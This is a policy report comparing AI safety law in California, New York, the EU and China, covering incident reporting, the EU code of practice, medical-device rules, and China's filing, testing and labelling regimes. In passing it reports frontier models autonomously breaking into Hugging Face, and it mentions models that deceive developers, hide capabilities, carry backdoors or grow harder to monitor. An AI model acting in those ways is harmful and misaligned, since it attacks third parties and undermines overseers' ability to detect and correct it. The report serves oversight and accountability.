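In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high risk" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the group said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before release (Fortune, 2026).

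OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify, in the safety report released with the model, that the extra safeguards were necessary only in narrower circumstances.

This defence is awkward because OpenAI wrote the rule and explained its meaning in a document released alongside the model the rule was supposed to govern. If courts readily accepted such explanations, frameworks would barely restrain companies. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. So OpenAI's best argument would be that its reading was correct, not merely sincere.

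In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, over OpenAI's Astra models. The group said OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for "loss of control" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint looks easier to check than the first, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document. Both complaints are allegations by a private group, not findings by the attorney general.

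The law faced a more damaging test in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI said that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. Frontier models had attacked another company on their own, which is close to what SB 53's drafters feared. Yet Pho reports that the law did not cover the incident, and that Wiener considers this a mistake.

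The attack appears to fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. No one was killed or injured, and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception, which counts only if a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Breaking into someone else's computers does not meet that test. New York copied the definition word for word, so a similar attack in 2027 could fall outside its law too. Near misses are often the most useful incidents for a regulator to hear about, but these laws require companies to report very few of them.

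In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", a year after lobbying against the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. The effect on competitors would depend on the revenue threshold. If it stays at $500 million, most start-ups will remain exempt from the heavier duties.

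The public cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported. The Office of Emergency Services keeps individual reports confidential, and its first yearly summary, with anonymized totals, is not due until 2027.

### The federal challenge to state laws

On 11 December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its stated aim is to avoid "50 discordant" state standards.

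The order cannot repeal SB 53 or excuse a company from obeying it. To override a state law, the president needs a federal statute or a regulation authorized by one. The administration therefore still needs Congress, and a clause in the Senate's draft AI bill would override state laws directly.

The order can direct agencies to act. The Justice Department can sue a state and ask a judge to block its law. Other agencies can use their existing powers over rules and grants. Each route takes time, and a state can contest it in court.

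The complaint about inconsistent standards is weak against these laws, since New York rewrote its act to match California's and Illinois followed both. California also tried to avoid conflict with federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state's Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's.

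Free speech could be a stronger ground for a challenge. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Courts tend to accept requirements to disclose plain facts about a product but are more suspicious of requirements to give opinions on contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California sided with the social media company X against a state law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

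A developer could argue that the likelihood of its model causing a catastrophe is similarly contested. California could answer that SB 53 makes a company describe its own procedures and test results in its own words, without prescribing a view on how dangerous AI is. The frameworks and published risk summaries are the parts most open to challenge, because a model's release date and languages are plain facts, and confidential reports to an emergency office differ from forced public speech. If a court struck those parts down, the rest of SB 53 could survive because its provisions are severable. California would still receive incident reports, but it could no longer hold companies to published promises.

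## The European Union's AI Act

Like the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, the European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies that develop the largest models. It also regulates particular uses of AI, so it covers both a firm that sells software for reading X-rays and the hospital that buys it. The Act binds foreign companies that sell in the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. The Act calls a developer that puts a system or model on the market its "provider".

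Most of the safety duties fall under one of two sets of rules. The rules for general-purpose AI models cover the models behind products such as ChatGPT, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. The rules for high-risk systems cover AI in sensitive uses, and national authorities will do most of the enforcement. (The Act also bans some practices outright, and Article 50 requires disclosure of some AI-generated content.)

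The Act's rules for AI models already apply. In July 2026, days before the first high-risk rules were due to start, the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

### Duties on general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission gave a rough test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that retrains somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A hospital that adapts a chatbot to its own records would use far less.

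Article 53 places four duties on providers. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators on request. They must tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, so that the maker of a medical chatbot, for example, can learn about weaknesses in the underlying model. They must have a policy for respecting copyright, and they must publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

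Article 51 sets the criteria for deciding which models pose systemic risk, including a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it does well on capability benchmarks or has many business users. The compute threshold is therefore a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommended, though the Commission normally relies on the provider's own calculation of training compute.

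Article 55 adds duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its computers from attack. The details of which tests to run and how much risk is too much are in a code of practice, not in Article 55.

### The code of practice

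Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright deal with Article 53. The safety and security chapter, which is only for models with systemic risk, turns Article 55 into a sequence:

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose. It must always consider help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.
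2. It analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Outside evaluators normally take part. The testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, including abilities it might hide.
3. It compares the results with levels of acceptable risk that it set in advance. These levels must be measurable and include a safety margin.
4. If a risk is too high, the provider reduces it, perhaps by filtering the training data or blocking dangerous requests, and then repeats the analysis. It does not release the model until the risk is acceptable.
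5. It gives the AI Office a full report on the model, with the test results and its reasons for going ahead, by the time the model goes on the EU market.
6. After release it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents.

The code requires developers to keep a safety margin but doesn't fix its size. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that can guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen, and in tests the model gets volunteers through seven of the ten steps. If the developer had chosen a wide margin, it would treat this result as too close to the limit and add safeguards, but with a narrow margin it could release the model as it is.

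Like California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act lets companies write their own standards, but Article 55 separately requires providers to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can object that a company's promises are too weak. The AI Office sees the full report, while the public may get only a summary. Providers do not need the office's approval for a release, and those acting in good faith can send a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later.

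The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A provider has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as an injury. The breaches include cyberattacks, so the code probably covers incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which apparently fell outside California's law. But the Act's model duties apply to models on the EU market, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

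### Who signed, and what the others must do

The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, but no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

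Companies that haven't signed the code have the same legal duties as those that have. They must show the Commission that they comply in some other way, and they can expect more questions. The Commission's guidelines suggest that they compare their own measures with the code and explain the gaps. But the recitals of the omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), state that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Although following the code gives a company good evidence that it is complying, the Commission can still conclude that it isn't.

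### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion, whereas the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation.

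The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

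On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 providers. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes one line of inquiry into the safety of the most advanced models and another into copyright and transparency. The copyright questions went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or had not published a summary of their training data.

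Ten days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. In extreme cases, he said, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

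According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

People can also report problems to the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. It also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively.

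The office may struggle to do so with its present staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each provider that received a letter. Testing a frontier model for cyberattack or weapons risks takes far more work than reading documents about it. The omnibus requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources" but doesn't set an amount.

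In November three civil society groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about this problem. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

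The letter identifies a real weakness, because a provider could escape Article 55 altogether by understating its training compute, and requests for information may not reveal this. Still, the Commission is in a stronger position than the US government was when it took Fable 5 offline. The Commission's power to withdraw a model comes from a published statute written for AI, and a provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

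### One imaging tool under the high-risk rules

Suppose the hospital with the chatbot also buys software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. The AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply to such software until 2 August 2028, but the law already sets out how they will work.

Because the software is a medical device, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, already applies to it. The regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong answer could seriously harm the patient. An independent company called a notified body must check any device in class IIa or above before its maker can sell it. The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a device that needs this check, or if such a device relies on it for safety.

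#### What the maker must build and prove

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for as long as the product is in use. The maker of the fracture tool would list foreseeable harms, such as a missed hip fracture or a doctor who stops looking carefully at unmarked X-rays. It would reduce those risks, judge whether what remains is acceptable, and test the tool against targets set beforehand. Device law already requires a similar process, and the AI Act lets the maker run one process for both.

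Article 10 covers data. The images used to train and test the tool must represent the patients it is meant for, and the maker must look for gaps and bias. An overall score can hide a serious gap. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 fractures, of which 40 are in children. The tool finds 922 of the 960 adult fractures and 28 of the 40 in children:

(922 + 28) / 1,000 = 95%

The maker of an AI tool that detects fractures on X-rays could truthfully advertise that it finds 95% of them, even if it misses 30% of those in children, whose growing bones look different. Article 10 would require the maker to have enough children's images to discover this. The maker may even use sensitive personal data, such as patients' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if no other data will do.

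Under Articles 11 to 13, the maker must write technical documentation for inspectors and build the tool to log events automatically. The maker must also give the hospital instructions that include the tool's accuracy and known limits and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. A hospital that treats many children could then check whether the tool works less well for them before buying it.

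Under Article 14, the maker must design the tool so that a person can oversee it. A radiologist should be able to see what the tool has marked, understand when it tends to fail, and overrule it. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no minimum score, so the maker and the notified body need some other way to decide whether a score of 95% is good enough.

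#### The outside check

Article 43 makes the AI requirements part of the assessment that medical device law already requires, so the maker doesn't need separate approval under each law. The notified body reviews the clinical evidence and the tool's data, logging and oversight in the same procedure. If the tool passes, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the tool.

The maker must have the tool assessed again if it makes a substantial change, unless it planned and documented that change at the first assessment. This exception should make it easier to retrain the tool on new images.

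Under the omnibus, notified bodies for medical devices may assess AI requirements if earlier checks have confirmed, among other things, their independence and competence. They must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the device rules start.

#### What the hospital must do

The Medical Device Regulation deals mainly with manufacturers, so Article 26 of the AI Act changes more for hospitals than for the companies that supply them.

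The hospital must use the tool according to its instructions and assign trained people with enough authority to oversee it. If the hospital controls the images that go into the tool, it must make sure they are suitable, and images from a clinic's old X-ray machine might not be. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell staff and their representatives before introducing the tool. If the hospital has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities.

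Patients get less from the Act than staff do. The right to an explanation of an individual decision covers only the uses listed in Annex III, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an unofficial copy of the current text. Annex III includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, but not medical imaging. If the tool missed a patient's fracture, the patient would have to rely on other laws to find out why.

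#### Monitoring and incidents

Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs throughout its life, following a written plan. The omnibus cancelled a compulsory template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The two laws require reports of different kinds of incident. If the tool misses a hip fracture and the patient's health seriously deteriorates as a result, the maker must report it under the Medical Device Regulation, normally within 15 days, or within ten if the patient dies. Article 73 of the AI Act has similar deadlines, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The maker might have to report under Article 73 if the tool consistently missed more fractures in women than in men and the difference amounted to unlawful discrimination. This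 division avoids two reports about the same injury, although a biased tool that injures patients could still require reports under both laws.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The European Parliament and the EU's member governments signed the omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. Without it, the rules for Annex III uses would have started on 2 August. The table shows the position in early December 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same new dates.

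| Rules | Original start | Start under the omnibus | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes, but models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 |
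| Commission's power to enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Disclosure of AI-generated content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with four extra months for older systems to add machine-readable marks | Yes |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

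One duty already applies to the hospital's use of the fracture tool. Since February 2025 the Act has required organisations that use AI to train their staff in it. The omnibus weakened this requirement, so a hospital must now "take measures to support" its staff's knowledge of AI but doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The new dates do not cover systems already on sale. If the maker sells the first copy of the fracture tool in July 2028, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, but it is not obvious that every public hospital counts as a public authority.

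This exemption could discourage makers from improving their products. A company that discovers its tool is poor at finding children's fractures would probably want to retrain it. But if the retraining counts as a significant change, the tool would lose its exemption and have to meet all the high-risk requirements. Device law would still require the company to deal with a known danger, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

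#### Why medical devices stayed in the Act

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product safety laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, but almost none of them apply directly to products covered by Section B laws. AI in Section B products is still called "high-risk", but its maker follows the law for that product, and lawmakers are supposed to add AI requirements to that law over time.

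Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a separate plan to simplify device law, included an amendment that would move them to Section B. CPME (2026), from the Standing Committee of European Doctors, quotes the clause. In the spring, members of the European Parliament tried to make the same change through the omnibus.

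They did not succeed. In the final omnibus, the European Union moved only machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. It also required the Commission to add matching safety requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law or another Section A law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the overlapping AI requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and most of the provider's other duties, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26 or the duties on monitoring and incident reports.

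### The case against the high-risk rules, and the case against delay

#### Duplication and cost

*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the device industry's trade association MedTech Europe, objects to two overlapping sets of rules. It would prefer notified bodies to handle the AI requirements entirely within device law. It does not call for abolishing those requirements, and it warns that the omnibus might "strip away AI-specific obligations under the banner of simplification". RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at a conference in Barcelona also wanted a simpler framework for AI in health products.

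The Act already lets a maker avoid much of this duplication by keeping one set of technical documents, running one risk management process and going through one assessment. In the omnibus recitals, lawmakers argued that the AI Act complements product law because it deals with problems particular to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. That argument is fair in principle, but in practice a company must work out for itself which parts of its existing files satisfy which law, because the Commission's guidelines on combining the requirements are not due until August 2027.

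The best-known cost figures come from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. It estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk system, costing about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together, these expenses are roughly 5% to 9% of the system's cost. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a new quality management system much higher, at €193,000 to €330,000 per company. Device law already requires device makers to have such a system, so they would mostly be extending an existing one.

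These estimates are a weak guide to today's costs because they predate the final text, and the economists who made them had no technical standards to work from. They also don't isolate the extra cost of complying with two laws at once, which is what device makers care about most.

#### Missing standards

The complaint about standards is more convincing. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, and technical standards are supposed to turn those phrases into tests engineers can run. A maker that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without standards, the maker of the fracture tool would have to guess how many children's X-rays are enough, and its notified body might disagree.

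Member states were also late in naming their enforcement contacts. 高, citing the European Parliament's research service, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for enforcement, though the deadline was August 2025. In the omnibus recitals, lawmakers gave both delays as reasons for postponing the rules.

This is a good argument for some delay, but it doesn't justify moving devices out of Section A, because late standards are a temporary problem. If the bodies writing them finish by 2028, the main practical objection to applying the AI Act to devices will be much weaker.

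#### What delay leaves unprotected

Device law already protects patients, as critics of the high-risk rules can point out. With or without the AI Act, the fracture tool needs clinical evidence, a notified body's certificate and continued monitoring. From August 2028, the high-risk rules will add duties that device law doesn't spell out in the same way, such as checking whether the training data represents the patients and, for the hospital, keeping logs and appointing a trained overseer.

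In *Medical AI at Risk* (March 2026), Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, argued against the attempt to move medical devices to Section B. It said that medical AI would still be called high-risk but would "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". It also rejected copying the AI requirements into device law as a substitute.

The group is right about the immediate legal effect, because only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply to Section B products. Lawmakers could copy the rules on data and oversight into device law fairly easily, since those rules apply to manufacturers. The hospital's duties would be harder to copy and are the most likely to be left out, because device law has few provisions for hospitals.

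CPME, which represents European doctors, did not ask for the move either and instead wanted more guidance for industry "without changing current frameworks". It stressed that EU law needs to be stable.

The omnibus did not settle the matter, because the Commission's separate reform of device law is still in progress. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee approved its version on 3 December 2026, largely keeping the Commission's proposal. On the same day TÜV-Verband (2026), an association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The association has a financial interest in such checks because its members earn money from them, but its warning also suggests that the move to Section B is still possible.

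The full Parliament and the member governments have not yet agreed on the reform. Meanwhile, the maker of a tool like the one in this example must prepare for AI Act requirements that may no longer apply to it directly by August 2028.

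## China's tests before launch and compulsory labels

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must usually assess its safety and file it with the government first. A Chinese national standard sets how many questions testers should ask and what share of the answers must be acceptable, whereas the American and European laws on frontier models let developers decide what test result is good enough. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

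### How a service reaches the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August, according to Conventus Law (2023). They cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

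The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning roughly that they could spread opinions or move people to act together. A general chatbot clearly qualifies. A hospital chatbot that only answers questions about medicines is a less obvious case. For a service that qualifies, the process has four steps:

1. The company assesses its training data, the model's answers and its safeguards.
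2. It files the service with the CAC's provincial office. It must also file the algorithm with the central CAC, a burden that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call a "dual filing" requirement.
3. Officials review the material, and the service completes its filing with the national CAC.
4. The company displays the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.

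A company has less to do if it builds on a model that somebody else has already filed. If it calls that model over the internet, it only has to register its application with the local office. A hospital could therefore avoid the full process by using a filed model this way.

The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but the process works more like a licence because companies must complete it before a public launch. Foreign companies go through it too. According to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple completed a filing that extended Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

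The register held 64 generative AI services in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). It held 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it held 1,245, and another 955 applications had been registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing.

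### The test

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out the method. This national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with universities and government institutes. The standard is "recommended", so it isn't binding by itself. But it is meant to support filing and registration, and a company that ignored it would have to persuade officials in some other way.

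#### Training data

Before collecting data from a website or supplier, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect from that source. It checks again after collection and discards the source if the share exceeds 5%.

It then filters everything that remains. To test the filtering, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also inspects at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.

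The rule on personal information is much stricter. Testers draw at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in a thousand lacked both, the chance of drawing 4,000 items without finding any would be:

0.999^4000 ≈ 2%

A company that trains on text from the open web would struggle to meet that requirement through consent. It would probably have to rely on the other legal grounds, since Chinese privacy law permits reasonable use of information people have already made public.

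#### Questions and refusals

The company or an outside tester then asks the model questions from three banks. The main bank covers 31 types of risk, and the other two test when the model refuses to answer. Testers must update all three at least once a month.

| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, as judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
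| Answers free of all 31 risks, as judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

The last two tests complement each other, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first of the two and fail the second completely.

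Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. People find 930 of 1,000 answers acceptable and software finds 945 of 1,000 acceptable, so it passes both tests of content. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions that it must refuse, which is 96% and another pass. But it also refuses 18 of the 300 questions that it must answer:

18 / 300 = 6%

The limit is 5%, or 15 refusals, so the chatbot fails. The standard requires a model to meet every target for its output, so good scores on the other targets can't compensate.

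The company loosens the model's filter and tries again. The chatbot now wrongly refuses only 12 questions, or 4%. But it refuses only 284 of the questions it must refuse, one short of the 285 needed for 95%, so it fails again. The company has to train the model to tell the two kinds of question apart, since making it more or less cautious just moves the errors from one test to the other.

#### What a pass can hide

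A 90% pass mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, but this may be less lax than it sounds. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's raw output, before any other processing, so the company's keyword filters may block some of the bad answers before the public sees them.

A bigger problem is that the standard averages results across risks and sets no separate pass mark for each one. The main bank may contain as few as 20 questions on a given risk, such as danger to someone's physical or mental health. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten of them. A model that got all ten wrong would lose only one percentage point and could still pass easily.

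### Political content and safety

The 31 risks fall into five groups, which range from political offences to bad medical information.

| Group | Types of risk | Questions per type, at least | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
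| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Three of the eight types in the first group are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state; harming national security, interests or image; and inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability. The other five include promoting terrorism and violence, which other governments also want chatbots to avoid.

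The standard covers the political types much more heavily than physical harm. It requires at least 150 questions on the political types combined in the main bank, and at least 60 in the bank of questions that the model must refuse. It also requires at least 600 entries on them in a compulsory library of 10,000 keywords, which the company updates every week. For harm to somebody's health, the standard requires 20 questions in the main bank and sets no minimum for the keyword library or the refusal test.

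A general model must also answer questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" without saying anything that falls into the first group. A company therefore can't avoid political trouble by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* also finds that the 2023 measures are particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content. These concerns differ from the frontier risks that the California and EU rules address. None of the 31 types explicitly covers help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks by AI, or loss of human control. A tester might count instructions for a bomb under terrorism, or under a catch-all for other illegal content, but the standard doesn't require testing whether a model could help someone build one. A model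 as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview could pass every test in the table if its answers were inoffensive.

The standard includes some technical security requirements. Companies must look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and monitor for users who try to manipulate the model or steal its data. They must reassess the model after an important update. For medical information and psychological counselling, they need extra safeguards that match the risk. These duties are useful, but the standard gives no figures for them comparable to its question counts and pass marks.

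### Compulsory labels

The CAC and three other bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September. The measures place duties on the company that generates a file, the platform that distributes it and the user who posts it.

China requires visible labels on AI-generated content that might confuse or mislead the public, such as a synthetic voice or face. The company whose service generates such a video must put the label on the opening frame and around the player. In text and audio, the label can go at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between.

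The company must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The label records that AI made the content, which company's service produced it, and a reference number. The measures encourage companies to add watermarks to the content itself but don't require them.

The technical standard GB 45438-2025 sets out the detailed labelling rules. Tech Jacks Solutions' guide to four Chinese AI standards lists it as the only mandatory one, so Chinese law regulates the format of labels more strictly than the testing of models. The height of label text on an image must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side, which is 50 pixels for an image of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels. The label at the start of a video must last at least two seconds.

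Platforms then have to check what users upload and display a notice of their own. The wording depends on the evidence.

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | AI generated the content |
| No hidden label, but the user declares that AI made it | AI may have generated the content |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that AI generated the content |

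In all three cases the platform adds its own name and a reference number to the metadata, which should help investigators trace how a fake spread. Before listing an app, app stores must ask whether it generates content with AI and check its labelling.

People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The rules allow one exception for visible labels, when a user asks for a file without one, for example to use in a film. The company may provide the file, with its hidden label still in place, once the user has accepted responsibility for labelling it. The company must keep a record for at least six months.

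The second and third rows of the table matter because metadata is easy to lose. If someone takes a screenshot of an AI-generated image, the new file won't contain the hidden label, so the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detection software.

### Enforcement

The labelling measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws. The CAC often enforces its rules through campaigns. In April 2025, before the labelling measures took effect, it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, including services that had launched without filing. In June it announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 pieces of content and acted against about 3,700 accounts.

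Those figures show that the CAC removes products on a large scale, but they are weak evidence about the enforcement of labelling rules because the campaign covered many offences at once. *China TMT*, an update from the law firm Bird & Bird, describes AI enforcement as "significantly intensified" in late 2025. But the first evidence it gives is 73 newly filed services, and a filing is a sign of compliance rather than punishment.

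Official totals also count only what officials found, so they can't be used to calculate what share of AI-generated videos on Chinese platforms carry a label. An independent researcher could estimate that by generating a few hundred videos, uploading half with their metadata and half without, and counting the notices that appear.

### The case for the system and the objections to it

The best argument for the Chinese approach is that it already operates as a large-scale approval system. More than a thousand services have been through it, while the US government still tests frontier models by agreement and the EU's AI Office has few staff to evaluate them. The standard specifies what engineers must measure and what score they need. Its limit on needless refusals is also worth copying by other governments, since a medical chatbot that refuses ordinary questions about doses can harm patients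 too.

The growth of the register suggests that the process hasn't stopped companies from launching products. Chinese open models also took 17.1% of global downloads over a year, against 15.8% for American ones, according to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). This is weaker evidence, because a developer abroad who downloads a model doesn't need the CAC's approval to use it.

#### Speech

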